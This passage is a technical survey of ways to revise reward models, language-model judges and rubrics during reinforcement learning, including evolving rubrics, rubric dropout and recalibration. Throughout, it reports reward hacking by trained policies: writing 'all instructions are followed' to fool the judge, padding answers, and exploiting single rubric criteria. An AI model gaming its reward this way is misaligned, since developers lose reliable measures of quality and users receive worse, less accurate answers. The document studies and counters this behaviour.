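A developer can test any of these corrections with far fewer labels than retraining needs. The developer samples pairs of the policy's current answers and scores them with the old and the corrected reward model. Annotators then label only the pairs that the two models rank differently, because the other pairs cannot show which model is more accurate.

If the original and corrected reward models disagree on 20% of pairs and the corrected one is right on 65% of those, its accuracy is 6 points higher. Detecting this difference takes about 85 labels on the pairs where they disagree, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, or about 350 if annotators mislabel a quarter of those pairs.

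Counting the disagreements, even before anyone labels them, puts an upper bound on how much the correction changed accuracy. If the two models rank only 2% of pairs differently, accuracy can't have changed by more than 2 points. The count would be a quick way to check whether importance weights between 0.95 and 1.05 have any real effect.

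## Revising language-model judges and rubrics during training

In many training runs, the score comes from a general-purpose language model that reads a rubric written for the prompt. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it (sₖ = 1) or not (sₖ = 0). The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Some rubrics also give faults a negative weight and count only the positive weights in the denominator.

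A language-model judge may have no preference dataset for the policy to move away from. It may also handle unfamiliar answers better than reward models that output only a number, which Liu and colleagues describe as especially unreliable outside their training data. But the judge has its own biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists a tendency to overrate long, flattering or self-praising answers. A rubric also covers only what its author thought of, so the reward's error can still grow as the policy's answers change.

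Adding a criterion to the rubric can be enough to fix a judge that the policy has learned to mislead. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following instructions, the policy learned to write lines such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The developers fine-tuned the judge and added two criteria to every rubric to check for such tricks. They report that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments.

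### Judge errors and missing criteria

A new criterion helps most when the rubric is at fault rather than the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

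Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The share of errors among new credits also grows when the policy runs out of real improvements, so the rise doesn't have to mean that the judge made more mistakes. But the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse on HealthBench. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

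Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. These proportions hardly changed during training or between judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. Rewriting a rubric could prevent some of them, for instance by splitting "mentions A and B" into two criteria. Preventing most of the others would take a better judge, because a weak judge would misread new criteria too.

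Even training with the strong judge did not clearly produce better answers. The panel models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

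The likely reason is that criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those penalizing errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from the same collection for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. The rubric rewards a brief answer, but it also rewards using two synonyms of the condition at least twice each and adding a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

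The natural remedy is to add criteria against false claims and padding, which Mahmoud and colleagues propose but did not test. The evidence for the problem also comes from a panel of language models. The researchers checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, which does not show that people would prefer the original model's answers overall.

They also propose a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer compares the per-token probability that the policy assigns to these answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this signal followed the panel's rubric scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them, whereas the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. However,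 the signal can't show what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without a rubric.

### Drawing criteria from the policy's current answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for missing criteria at every training step. For each prompt, their method:

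1. pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison policy, which is either the original model or the policy one step earlier;
2. has a language model, o3-mini, list differences that the rubric does not cover and turn them into weighted criteria;
3. merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria;
4. scores the current answers on the original and new criteria together, and updates the policy.

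In the published algorithm, the new criteria last for one step. The next time the prompt comes up, the search starts again from the original rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers meet it, so both score 9/9. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Suppose o3-mini turns the first addition into a criterion worth 4 points (an invented weight). The first answer then scores 13/13 and the second 9/13, so training favours the first.

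This revision would make the rubric worse. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion rewards a false claim. The instructions require o3-mini to base every criterion on the answers and not on its own knowledge, which keeps it from inventing requirements but also discourages it from checking facts.

To test the method, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with several kinds of rubric. The table gives its win rates on two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers.

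| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| The same, plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
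| The same, plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing two answers worked better than examining one. But the gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from about 8 points to about 3 after adjusting for length, so much of it comes from longer answers. The experiment also didn't track a stronger judge's scores during training, so it shows that the final policies were better, but not that the reward drifted less.

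### Dropping criteria that no longer separate answers

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model runs a search on each question and writes permanent criteria from what it finds. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the agent's current answers to a prompt, along with the material the agent retrieved, and proposes more criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths that the existing rubric misses, and negative ones penalize faults, such as copying sources word for word to score well on citations.

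After scoring the answers, the method discards any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the remaining criteria by the standard deviation of the answers' scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request to survey retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a language model look things up before it answers. The rubric began with one criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper to propose RAG. Some answers contained Python code for analysing survey data, which this criterion did not penalise. When the rubric was allowed to evolve, it gained a criterion penalising irrelevant code, and such answers became less common.

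Access to search also makes the criteria more specific. Of the evolving criteria, 52% stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those that a language model wrote without searching. A separate model with search access judged all the facts in the evolving criteria correct, compared with 94% of the facts in the criteria written without search. Basing criteria on search results could prevent mistakes like the one about limewater.

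Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but the evolving criteria explain only a small part of the gain. Training with the permanent criteria alone gave an average at most 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training went on. The method also does not depend on a stronger model. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when the GPT models wrote and applied the criteria, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model from which the agent was trained, did so.

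Discarding criteria that give every answer the same result has no effect on training at first. These studies train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, so a criterion that every answer meets makes no difference. But a negative criterion is also discarded once the policy stops the behaviour it penalizes, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the behaviour again if it returns.

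A new criterion, like a retrained reward model, has little effect once the policy has almost stopped writing better alternatives. If 99% of the policy's answers are padded and it writes 16 per prompt, only about 15% of prompts get an unpadded answer that the criterion can reward.

### Training on part of the rubric at a time

Yang and colleagues use rubric dropout, which changes which criteria count without changing the rubric's wording. At each step, it removes a random share of the criteria for each prompt but keeps at least three. All answers to a prompt get the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so dropout adds no calls.

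They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score answers to a separate benchmark. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same policy rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

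| Task and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The medical gains could be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2%, as in the table, and the other 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. The science results are more convincing, since dropout improved all six, by up to 7 points. Even in science, though, dropout only slowed the decline. By step 600, the largest science policy had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half of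 the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

Yang and colleagues suggest why dropout might work. Let δₖ be the difference between an answer's result on criterion k and the average for the prompt. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the answer's expected lead over the average shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which GRPO's rescaling largely cancels. The random choice also adds noise with variance

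f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

At f = 0.5, an answer that leads by 4 points on one criterion has the same expected lead as an answer that leads by 1 point on each of four, but the standard deviation of its lead is twice as large. Training should therefore reinforce an exploit of a single criterion more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. Dropout can't discourage a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover.

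Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing, dropping half of all criteria at random removes all three only about 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which beat ordinary dropout in all six settings by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs. In the other pair of runs, dropping similar criteria together did 1.1 points worse than ordinary dropout.

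They also tested giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differ most. The medical score averaged 27.0%, below the 28.2% without any change, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria. DR Tulu selects its added criteria in a similar way and still improved. The 1.2-point difference between single runs is too small to show which approach is better.

### Recalibrating the judge

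A developer can also keep the rubric and the judge and correct only the judge's probabilities. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* converts the judge's probability p that an answer is correct into

σ(a ln(p/(1 − p)) + b)

The researchers fitted a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then kept both values fixed. With these values, a raw probability of 90% becomes about 85%.

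Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar predictions. On the 25,600 answers from each run, it was 0.074 for this judge and 0.141 for the simpler softmax judge mentioned earlier. Both judges were built on the same 27-billion-parameter model and had the same kind of correction, but the softmax judge took its probabilities from the model's next-token predictions. The policies trained with them reached 76.8% and 75.5% accuracy, respectively, on a mathematics benchmark, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.16).

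The questions were all mathematics problems with known answers, and even there calibration was worse on harder ones. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. They suggest refitting a and b on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but they have not tried this in training.

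The same correction could apply to each criterion in a rubric, since each is also a yes-or-no question. But as long as a is positive, the correction never changes which of two answers has the higher probability of meeting a criterion. A judge that scores padded answers above good ones on a criterion will still do so after recalibration.

### Comparing scores across revisions

Every change to the rubric changes the scale of the reward. In the limewater example, the second answer's score fell from 100% to 69% although the answer was the same. If the average reward drops after a revision, the policy may have become worse or the criteria may have become stricter.

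To tell these apart, the developer can keep a fixed set of answers from several checkpoints and score all of them with the old and new rubrics at each revision. Suppose a developer revises the rubric at step 400 and gets these average scores (invented numbers):

| | Answers from step 200 | Answers from step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 62% | 70% |
| New rubric | 55% | 50% |

The training curve would show a sudden fall from 70% to 50%, but this fall doesn't measure a change in the policy. The rows are more useful because each compares the two checkpoints under the same rubric. The policy improved under the old rubric and became worse under the new one. Either the policy had learned to exploit the old rubric or the new criteria are wrong. Audit labels comparing answers from the two checkpoints can show which explanation is correct.

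Rescoring costs little. If each of 500 answers takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, rescoring them all costs about $0.50 with GPT-4o-mini and $12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the prices Yang and colleagues quote. Since a revision needs far fewer human labels than retraining, the earlier cost rule would allow much more frequent revisions.

Rezaei and colleagues, like Shao and colleagues, change the rubrics at every step, so rescoring after each change would be impractical. GRPO can train on such rewards because it compares only answers scored with the same criteria, but the average reward over time doesn't measure progress. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested their policies on separate prompts with human-written rubrics that never changed. Yang and colleagues similarly kept recording the score on the full rubric. However, a fixed rubric misses any fault that only the new criteria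 cover.

Training rewards are also hard to compare across runs. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a run. They suspect that the training judge and rubrics differed too much from those of the benchmarks. When each run develops its own criteria, the rewards are also on different scales.

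Replacing the judge also changes the scoring scale, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by using a dated version of GPT-4.1-mini as their judge. A developer who can't keep the version fixed can rescore the same answers with the same rubric at regular intervals. If the average score shifts by more than it usually varies between repeated scorings, the judge has probably changed.
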